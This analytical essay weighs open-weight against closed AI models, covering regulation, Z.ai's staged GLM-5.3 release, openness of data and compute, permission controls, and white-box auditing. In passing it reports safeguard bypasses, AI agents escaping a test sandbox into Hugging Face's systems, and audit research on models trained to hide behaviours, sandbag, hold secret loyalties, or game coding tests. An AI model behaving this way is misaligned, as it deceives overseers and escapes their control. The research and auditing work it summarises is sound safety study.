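The July statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails its tests. Amodei's June essay was more specific. According to the summary in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he wanted rules modelled on American aviation safety, under which outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and the government could block unsafe releases. Together, the two proposals would keep open-weight models legal in general but allow a government to forbid the publication of a particular one.

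Some critics think that is too close to a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) complains that the company just wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. This is uncharitable, since Anthropic's statement praises open weights, but he has a point about the effects, because a rule that covers both open and closed models won't affect them equally. Testers can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring switched on, but an open-weight model has to be safe without them because users can remove them.

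Bengio and colleagues therefore think that open-weight models need tests beyond those for closed models, to find out what an attacker could do by fine-tuning them. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found such tests reported only for OpenAI's gpt-oss, although other developers may have run them without reporting them.

A thorough test would therefore probably stop open-weight models at a lower level of ability than closed ones. Amodei's supporters can reply that this is fair, since both would face the same limit on risk and the open model would have less protection. Developers of open-weight models can answer that the result depends on how effective the tester assumes a provider's safeguards are. If a closed model's filters work less well in daily use than in the test, the rule would favour closed models for no good reason.

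### Whether closed models are safer in general

The claim that developers should withhold the weights of models above some level of danger is much easier to defend than the claim that closed models are always safer. Gomes describes the dominant policy debate as a choice between "open equals dangerous" and "closed equals safe". Yet the most careful arguments for restricting access don't take that position:

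| Source | View of open weights in general | View of the most dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for Anthropic | A public good if the model lacks dangerous capabilities | Test before release; his June proposal lets governments block unsafe models |
| Bengio and colleagues | Valuable for research and access, though safeguards are easier to remove | Developers shouldn't release weights without evaluating the risks |
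| Casper and colleagues | A good future includes both open and closed models | Some might enable serious misuse if open, even with safeguards |
| *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* | An important public good and a check on the power of leading labs | No workable defence exists yet, but the author doesn't support regulation today |

Casper and colleagues also warn that closing some models could hinder science or concentrate a lot of power, and that others could be very dangerous whether open or closed. All these sources do accept the narrower point that publishing a given model removes some ways of controlling it. That doesn't make every closed model safer than every open one. A closed model that can plan a cyberattack may well be more dangerous than a published model that can barely write a working program.

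It is hard to decide at what point a model becomes too dangerous to release openly. One approach is to estimate a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a terrorist can get the same help from a model that is already public, publishing another adds little risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5%, a regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor might approve all ten, even though together they would raise the risk by 63%. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, so any threshold currently depends heavily on judgement.

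Withholding a model also protects people only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only a few months, according to a UK AI Security Institute study cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*. That might be enough time for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can find, but far too little to build defences against biological attacks if Amodei is right that this takes years.

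Amodei's own example therefore shows that one company's restraint isn't enough. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too.

In an exchange quoted in the February forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, suggested that by 2028 closed AI systems could be so far ahead that governments using them would probably catch any terrorist group building a weapon with an older open model. He isn't confident of this. The post's author objects that this would require near-worldwide surveillance within about two years, and that AI able to help with bioweapons is arriving before the AI that is supposed to protect everyone from them. If the author is right, keeping the best models closed could require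 far more intrusive control over everyone who uses other models.

### Whether the provider's control is the public's

A company can monitor, repair and withdraw a model in its own interest, and the public may never learn why. The monitoring also endangers some of the people it is supposed to protect, because the records a provider uses to catch someone planning an attack could also help a government find Gladstein's dissident.

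Amodei concedes part of this objection. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but he admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay mainly about slowing AI development, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out this sentence. To address the problem, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

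Anthropic did not wait for a law before committing to work with outside evaluators, and it had begun doing so by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). This is better than relying on a company's own reports, but an invited evaluator can only find and report a problem. If the company refuses to fix it, the public needs an authority with the legal power to order it to. Banks take a supervisor's findings seriously largely because a regulator can act on them.

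It also matters which country's authority has that power. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the British government then began assessing how much damage losing access to frontier models would do to the country. If a British hospital relies on an American model, the provider is identifiable, but it answers to a government that the hospital's patients can't vote out.

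Closed access therefore makes public control possible but does not guarantee it. A regulator with strong powers can oversee one provider more easily than thousands of anonymous downloaders, but without such a regulator, closed access leaves the company in charge.

### Whether the argument serves closed companies' revenue

Anthropic makes its money from models that customers can't download. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Anthropic is alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on.

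David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily meet and its competitors can't. In his summary of the dispute, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise.

In a post on X in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also said Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for models that are further behind. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because powerful models need so much computing. Open weights help somewhat, he argued, but they mostly shift power towards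 whoever owns the most chips.

These exemptions would protect a start-up or a university laboratory, but they would do less for Moonshot or another developer whose open-weight models come close to the frontier, and those are the models that compete with Anthropic's. Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even if large chains find it easier to comply. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the number of restaurants is weak evidence of how many AI developers would survive strict rules.

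Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, challenges Amodei to support a law that would hurt Anthropic. The law would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, but not of models they keep for internal use. Gold argues that this would slow AI development. Refusing to back the law wouldn't prove that Anthropic was acting in bad faith, because Amodei considers monitoring and withdrawal essential, and the law would end both. The law might also encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves.

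Both sides have commercial interests, as Nvidia's chip sales show. These interests matter more when a claim is hard to check. Anyone can confirm that a developer cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. It is much harder for outsiders to check a company's account of how dangerous its unreleased models are, so independent testers should make that judgement.

### Whether restriction moves AI out of sight

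Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can move risks elsewhere without reducing them. Few countries can build their own frontier models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres where companies rent out computing power, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. For most other countries, adapting a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have AI they control.

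If access to such models disappeared and nothing replaced it, Gomes expects that some people would turn to unofficial copies and tools that nobody supervises, others would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and the rest would move to providers outside Western regulation. Outsiders can partly audit this activity now, and in each case they would see less of it.

His evidence comes mostly from related subjects. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

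Both cases show that people evade bans, but not what happens when developers withhold weights. The employees may well have been using hosted chatbots, whose providers can see every request. The smuggling also counts against Gomes's preference for building safeguards into chips over restricting models, because smugglers can get around controls on chips too. The market provides better evidence, since American companies keep their best models closed and the most-used open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Gomes predicts this migration, although low prices and good performance might explain it just as well.

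Gomes also compares open weights with encryption software. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because anyone could copy the code. Weights are just as easy to copy, but hardly any organisation can afford to train a leading model, whereas a few skilled programmers could write encryption software. A government can't stop people from copying a published model, but it may be able to persuade or compel the few companies that could publish the next one to keep it closed. This works only if companies in other countries hold back too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model under American chip restrictions and published the weights.

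Withholding the next model also wouldn't make people who run published models on private computers any harder to see, because their activity is already hidden. Outsiders would, however, lose the chance to study the new model and to follow the modified versions that people would post publicly.

Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and that their success depends on what people can use instead. He expects more activity to stay where auditors can see it if governments combine restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. Supporters of closed models could adopt this proposal, but they would have to decide who pays for a clinic in Brazil to use the monitored service and whether the clinic gets any say in how the provider runs it.

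## Two further views on staged release and on control outside the weights

A developer can release a model in stages, letting a few people use it first, then more, and deciding whether to publish the weights after seeing what happens. Other people think the dispute over weights leaves out much of what determines who controls a decision. Some want the training data and code published too, some worry about who owns the chips, and some care most about what the finished product allows a model to do.

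### The stages and the powers they hand over

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is the company's plan for reconciling ownership with the risk of misuse. The company accepts that publishing every model's weights would be unsafe. Before widening access, a developer would ask what harm the model could do, including with its safeguards removed, and whether society is ready for it. Readiness might mean that software companies have had time to fix the flaws the model can find. The developer would then pick the most open option the evidence supports.

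The plan describes five kinds of access, which give people quite different powers:

| Stage | Purpose | What outsiders gain | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model | No power over the model, only its answers | All four powers |
| Fine-tuning API for vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | The power to change it, within the provider's rules | All four powers, including the ability to revoke access |
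| White-box access for vetted researchers | Study how the model fails | The power to see inside it, and to change it in experiments | All four powers, though it can't recall any copies that researchers hold |
| Monitored access for the public | Learn how people misuse the model | No power over the model, only its answers | All four powers |
| Public weights | Let anyone own and adapt the model | The powers to change, stop and keep their own copies, and to see part of how they work | Power over its own copy only |

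The earlier stages can inform the decision to take the last step, but they can't make that step reversible. They also don't help Gladstein's dissident.

Parts of the plan have precedents. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Thinking Machines compares this to telling a software company about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before it becomes public. For white-box access, the company points out that researchers learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights. That is a good reason to give researchers access, but the researchers who made this discovery didn't need anyone's permission. A vetting scheme would have to admit the people who are likely to make the next such discovery, including some whose findings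 would embarrass the developer.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on how dangerous a model is. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, credentialed researchers could apply to download it, as they do for genetic and health data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox without getting the raw weights. If no tier was safe enough, the developer wouldn't release the model.

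The choice between a download and a sandbox matters because only the download lets a researcher keep the model. A researcher with a copy can repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has lost interest or dislikes the results, but can also leak the model. Özcan and colleagues recognise that their approach costs money to run and might leave most of the world without access to the most capable models, but they think that may be the safest course. Thinking Machines is more hopeful that a model too dangerous to publish today could become safe to publish once defences improve, although it doesn't promise that this will happen for every model.

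### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a short version of staged release with GLM-5.3, which it launched on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, this ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the model scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

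Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that during the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and worked on its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. OpenAI had done so in July 2025, before its own open-weight release. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

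It is hard to tell what the two weeks achieved. Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *GLM-5.3*, an article on a German technology site, that outsiders can't judge this, and the model card gives no results from the safety evaluation. Before it had finished testing, Z.ai also announced roughly how long the delay would last. It might have waited longer if the tests had gone badly, but it didn't say what result would have led it to.

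Several outside assessments appeared only after the weights were public:

- On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
- On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor.
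- In late October, the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

If these testers had finished in August, Z.ai could have acted on their findings. By the time they reported, the company could only publish a better version and hope people switched to it.

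Z.ai kept some power over the largest hosting companies. Its licence requires a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review before it offers GLM-5.3 as a service. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said only such companies need the review, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Big cloud companies are easy to find and sue, so the clause may well work on them, but it doesn't restrain smaller hosts or people who run the model on a private server. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service.

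Z.ai had a serious argument for publishing. It said that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have the same defensive tools as large companies. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, after safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping. A small team in the same position could spend days applying for trusted access while an attacker was inside its systems.

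The case also shows that testing a model before release can miss what it could do after further training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. A tester who had cleared GLM-5.2 on its ExploitBench score would have missed that more training could double that score. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, others with enough skill and computing power could in principle have achieved the same improvement. Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models after training them to comply with harmful requests. This is better than testing them as released, but it doesn't show how capable the models would be if someone trained them to hack.

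### What should open the next stage

None of these schemes specifies what evidence should move a model to the next stage. Z.ai gave a length of time instead. Thinking Machines admits it has yet to work out what results would justify wider access, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process and how to measure society's readiness. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and suggest using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets a defined standard.

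Without a criterion, staged release could end up only delaying the release of every model. Under Thinking Machines' plan, the developer judges whether its own model is ready, even if it stands to profit from the release. An outside body could make that judgement more credible, but it would need access early enough to affect the decision and the authority to block the release.

Staging also gains time only until competitors release models with similar abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report.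 That is a real benefit, although finding a flaw is easier than getting every user to install the repair. A further two weeks of staging by a company that already trails the leaders adds much less.

Evidence about one model also goes out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. It cites a July test of Kimi K3 by the American and British institutes, in which the model failed to run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. This is reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and scored much higher.

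Advocates of staged release agree with supporters of closed models that a host's ability to monitor and revoke access is worth keeping while the danger is unclear. They also agree with Thinking Machines' ownership argument that public weights are usually a good final outcome. Staging would look pointless if models always advanced to the next stage regardless of test results, or if rivals routinely published equivalent models before the stages were complete. In hacking, the shrinking gap suggests that early publication by rivals is becoming a serious problem.

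### Data and code as well as weights

Some supporters of openness think that even the last stage is too limited. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) judges a release by four freedoms from software: to use, study, modify and share it without asking permission. People with only the weights can run and fine-tune a model, but they can't fully study or modify it. The organisation therefore wants developers to also publish the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how they built it.

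James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), makes the same complaint in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), where he calls open weights "open distribution". He wants universities to build and study leading models themselves, since they can work on questions with no clear path to revenue.

This demand is mostly about the power to see. With the weights alone, the hospital's engineers can measure how much the triage model underrates chest pain in women and try to train the fault away. A researcher who also had the training data could check whether its medical texts describe chest pain as anxiety more often in women than in men. If they do, other models trained on the same texts may have the same fault.

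Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives examples of research that used Olmo, the non-profit institute's model family. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used its weights and training data to study demographic bias in clinical uses. Another group, from Arb Research and several universities, used Olmo 3's data and intermediate versions to show that reworded copies of test questions can make models look more capable than they are. The finding matters to anyone who chooses a model by its test scores, including people who will never look at training data.

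Advocates of full openness concede that open weights are progress. Landay also concedes that closed models aren't necessarily less safe at present, though relying on a few of them concentrates any undetected failures. Full openness doesn't help anyone monitor or withdraw a model, and Özcan and colleagues argue that it can increase misuse, because publishing the data and code makes it easier to retrain a model for another purpose. They also recognise that developers may have legitimate reasons to withhold data, such as privacy. The Open Source Initiative's option of describing the data in detail instead of releasing it could protect patients whose records it contains, but researchers who need to search those records still couldn't do so.

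The case for publishing data would be weaker if researchers could answer the same questions from the weights alone, or if a few vetted researchers with private access found the same faults. It would also be weaker if misuse of fully open models were noticeably worse than misuse of open-weight ones. Ai2's examples show that full access is useful for research, but they don't compare it with those alternatives.

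### Computing power after openness

Publishing everything about a model doesn't give people the computers to train or run it. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) that openness alone doesn't make the industry less concentrated. They accepted that it can bring transparency and let people reuse and extend a system. But they said a few large companies would still control the computing power, much of the data and the main development tools, and could profit when others built on their models.

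In 2024, the obvious worry was that American technology companies would use openness to strengthen their position. Now that Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, Landay warns that merely downloadable models could leave people with the "same concentration of power, different flag". Scott predicts a two-tier arrangement in which companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft spread customisable models throughout the economy, while a few frontier developers help define the dangers of the most powerful systems and write the rules for them.

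The dependence on chips remains. Even the most compressed version of GLM-5.3 that Cornelißen lists takes up 217 gigabytes, so most people who use it will rent somebody else's hardware. Cornelißen notes that the model also runs on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which gives a little more choice of supplier. A buyer who can choose between Nvidia and Huawei depends less on either one. But both are giant companies whose sales governments try to control, so control of computing is still hardly widespread.

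Small, specialised models offer better evidence that outsiders can escape some of this dependence. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) built a search component at the University of Waterloo that reorders search results to put the most relevant first. They trained it from scratch on public data instead of starting from another organisation's open-weight model, as is usual, and they report that it is competitive with models built the usual way. Most of their experiments used no more than a handful of GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI.

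Their standard for openness is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's. They draw a model's history as a network in which each point is a dataset or a set of weights, and each connection is a computation that turns some of these into others. A model is "fully open and sovereign" only if every earlier point and connection is public and free of proprietary parts. If a hospital fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro and published all its own work, the resulting model would still fail this test, because Moonshot hasn't published the original model's training data. The researchers admit that the tracing has to stop somewhere, and they stop at datasets already standard in their field.

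A university can therefore own a useful part of a search system from beginning to end, but this doesn't mean it could do the same with a general-purpose model. Lin and colleagues exclude coding and general reasoning from their aims and expect early systems to combine open parts with closed ones, perhaps with a closed frontier model coordinating the search. If universities or public bodies could cheaply train competitive general models on hardware from many suppliers, Widder and his colleagues' critique would be much weaker.

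The critique applies to closed models at least as much as to open ones, because a customer of a closed model depends on its provider as well as on the companies that supply the chips. It is therefore a poor reason to keep weights private, though it justifies doubting that publishing them will spread power very far unless somebody also pays for public computing.

### Permissions, approvals and logs

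Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, thinks the debate pays too much attention to model release. In *Responsibility follows control*, he points out that people decide which data a model can reach, which tools it can use and whether it can act without approval. For example, a model can produce a command to delete a database, but the command does nothing unless the surrounding software has permission to run it.

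In the hospital example, the software could show a model's estimate of how urgent a case is, require a nurse to confirm it before the queue changes, log both judgements and allow a doctor to reverse them. These controls work the same way whether the model is open or closed. They let the hospital stop an individual decision, and a regulator can examine the log afterwards. They don't correct a model that underrates the urgency of chest pain, so the nurse still has to notice the mistake.

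Controls outside the model have an important advantage over instructions because they can work even if the model doesn't comply. A database, for example, can reject a command whatever the model produces. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. But external controls can fail too. Weeks before GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI controlled both the closed models and the environment meant to contain them.

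Margaret Mitchell and colleagues go further than Buytaert in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They compare levels of autonomy, from software in which a model has no effect on what the program does next to agents that write and run their own code without constraints set by people. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that developers shouldn't build agents of the last kind. Buytaert would leave more to the product builder, who can choose permissions to suit the task. Both positions would be less convincing if approval became a formality, which could happen if a person had to confirm several hundred actions a day and stopped reading them.

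Buytaert would assign responsibility to whoever controlled the relevant choice. Model developers would answer for testing and release, websites such as Hugging Face for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers have to meet vehicle standards, drivers need licences, and bars can lose their liquor licences. He once wanted something like the American drug regulator for software, but now thinks that approach is a poor fit, because the regulator approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses.

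This works well when a bank or hospital sets the permissions, but poorly against an attacker, who can give a downloaded model every permission and turn off the logs. Buytaert firmly supports open weights, but he accepts that the moment a very dangerous model's weights are published could be the last when anyone has meaningful control over it.

He would therefore let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that publishing the model would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

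This is closer to a usable rule than anything in the staged-release plans, but one government could rarely meet its second condition while companies abroad were free to publish equivalent models. Each government could correctly conclude that acting alone would achieve little, so none would act. For the most dangerous models, Buytaert's rule probably needs an agreement between the countries whose companies can build them.

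## Whether access to the weights shows why a model decided as it did

Anyone can inspect a downloaded model, as supporters of open weights often say, but the file holds billions of numbers and no rules that a person could read. If a hospital's triage model ranks a woman with chest pain below a man with a sprained ankle, an engineer has to run the model and experiment on it to find out why, because nobody can find the reason by reading the file.

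White-box access, which covers a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs, makes these experiments much more powerful. An auditor can repeat a decision exactly, see the probabilities behind it, read the activity inside the network, and change it to see whether the answer changes.

### Repeating a decision and seeing its probabilities

The software around a language model usually picks each word at random from the more probable ones, so the same patient record can come back as "urgent" on Monday and "routine" on Tuesday. Someone who runs the model can fix the random choices so that the same record gets the same answer. They can then change "man" to "woman" in the record and attribute any difference in the answer to that word. Michaelov and colleagues warn that the hardware, the software version and the numerical precision of the weights can also alter the output, so an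 auditor has to hold those fixed too.

They also found that closed APIs don't offer fully repeatable answers. A customer can partly get around this by sending each version of the record hundreds of times and comparing the averages. That costs more, and it fails if the provider updates the model halfway through.

The probabilities can show a bias that doesn't appear in the answers. Suppose the triage model gives "urgent" a probability of 58% for a man's record and 52% for an otherwise identical woman's record, with "routine" taking the rest. If the software always picks the more likely word, it labels both patients urgent, and a customer who sees only the text misses the six-point gap that an auditor can see in the probabilities. In closer cases, a gap like this could lead the software to label a woman routine when it would label a man with the same record urgent.

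Asking a chatbot how confident it is doesn't give the same information. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a language model can't directly access its own probabilities, so the figure it writes may not match them. A provider could send the actual probabilities along with the text without publishing any weights. The 58% is only the model's probability for a word, not the chance that the patient is in danger.

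### Reading internal activity with a probe

As a model processes a record, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to check whether they contain a particular piece of information.

Suppose auditors suspect that the triage model works out a patient's sex even when the record doesn't state it. They take the records of patients whose sex they know, delete every direct mention of it, run the model on each record and save the activations from one layer. They then fit this formula:

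p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and the list w and the number b are part of the probe, not the model. To get w·h, the auditors multiply each number in w by the matching number in h and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the patient is a woman.

Real lists of activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, then:

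w·h + b = (1.5 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) − 1 = 1.5

p = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

The probe gives an 82% probability that this patient is a woman. If it correctly classifies the sex of nine out of ten patients it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain information about sex.

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model used it to rank anyone. If a record mentions a gynaecology appointment, the activations can reflect that whether or not it affects the ranking. Similarly, a recruiter who has read a CV may be able to name the applicant's home town without having taken it into account.

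A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes false findings in which probes and several other methods produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights were random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. To check for this kind of error, the auditors should fit the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the triage model. If that probe does nearly as well, the first result is weak evidence of what the model learned.

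Despite these problems, activations can reveal information that a model withholds. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) studied models that keep a secret, such as the user's gender. While one model was refusing to reveal the user's gender, its activations showed strong signals for "female". The researchers reason that a model must represent a secret internally to use it. But a model can also represent many facts that don't affect its answer, so finding a fact in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

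### Changing the activity to test for a cause

To test whether sex affects the ranking, the auditors can change the activations partway through the model's computation and let the model finish. In the example, subtracting w from h gives (0.5, 1.5). The probe's score becomes (1.5 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 1.5) − 1 = −1, and p falls to about 0.27. The later layers then use activations that the probe rates as more like a man's.

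If this change makes the model rate women's cases as more urgent, and equally large changes in random directions don't, the auditors have good evidence that the direction they changed affects the ratings. But that direction might also represent age or pregnancy, so they would need to repeat the test on patients matched for both to check whether sex itself is the cause.

A customer who only exchanges text with a closed model can't do this. They can swap "man" for "woman" in the record, which is often enough to show that a model discriminates. The swap is less useful when the model infers a patient's sex from a dozen small clues, because the customer would have to find and change all of them.

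### Whether auditors with white-box tools find more

More ways to examine a model help only if they uncover faults that ordinary questioning misses. Researchers test this by training a hidden behaviour into a model and challenging auditors to find it. In one exercise from 2025, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. The results of such exercises are hard to interpret if the teams with the weights also have the training data, because the data alone might be enough to find the hidden behaviour. The same people also can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

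Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided both problems by using an AI agent as the auditor and never giving it the training data. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used either example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to disclose the behaviour when asked, either by having it imitate evasive answers alone or by also penalising answers that gave the behaviour away. These combinations produced 56 models.

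The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the auditor had | Looks inside the model? | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
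| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that forces many different openings on the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honest answers | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model, but they did need control over the exact text it receives and continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has that control, but a provider can refuse it to customers. Access to the weights can therefore help an auditor a great deal, even one who never examines the model's activations.

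The white-box tools had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and then imitated evasive answers, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had also been penalised for giving themselves away, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Shifting activations towards honesty hurt the auditor's performance overall, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the auditor wasted time investigating.

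One success involved a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when users brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that researchers can label, such as "AI governance". It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that do not use the model's internals.

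The auditor also failed to follow up useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a more capable agent might have followed the clue, so these results could understate the value of white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than faults that develop during ordinary training.

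Questioning has serious limits too. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to serve a particular party's interests only under certain conditions. Five fixed questioning techniques detected the loyalty only when the auditors knew whom the model served; knowing the conditions that triggered it wasn't enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A hospital that has only questioned its triage model shouldn't conclude that the model has no hidden faults, though neither result shows that looking inside a model would reveal them.

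### How much of a model researchers can explain

Each of these methods tests something narrow, such as whether a model uses a patient's sex. A full explanation of a decision would trace how every relevant part of the network contributed to it. Two of the best-equipped laboratories have stopped making such explanations their main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that a model's written text doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

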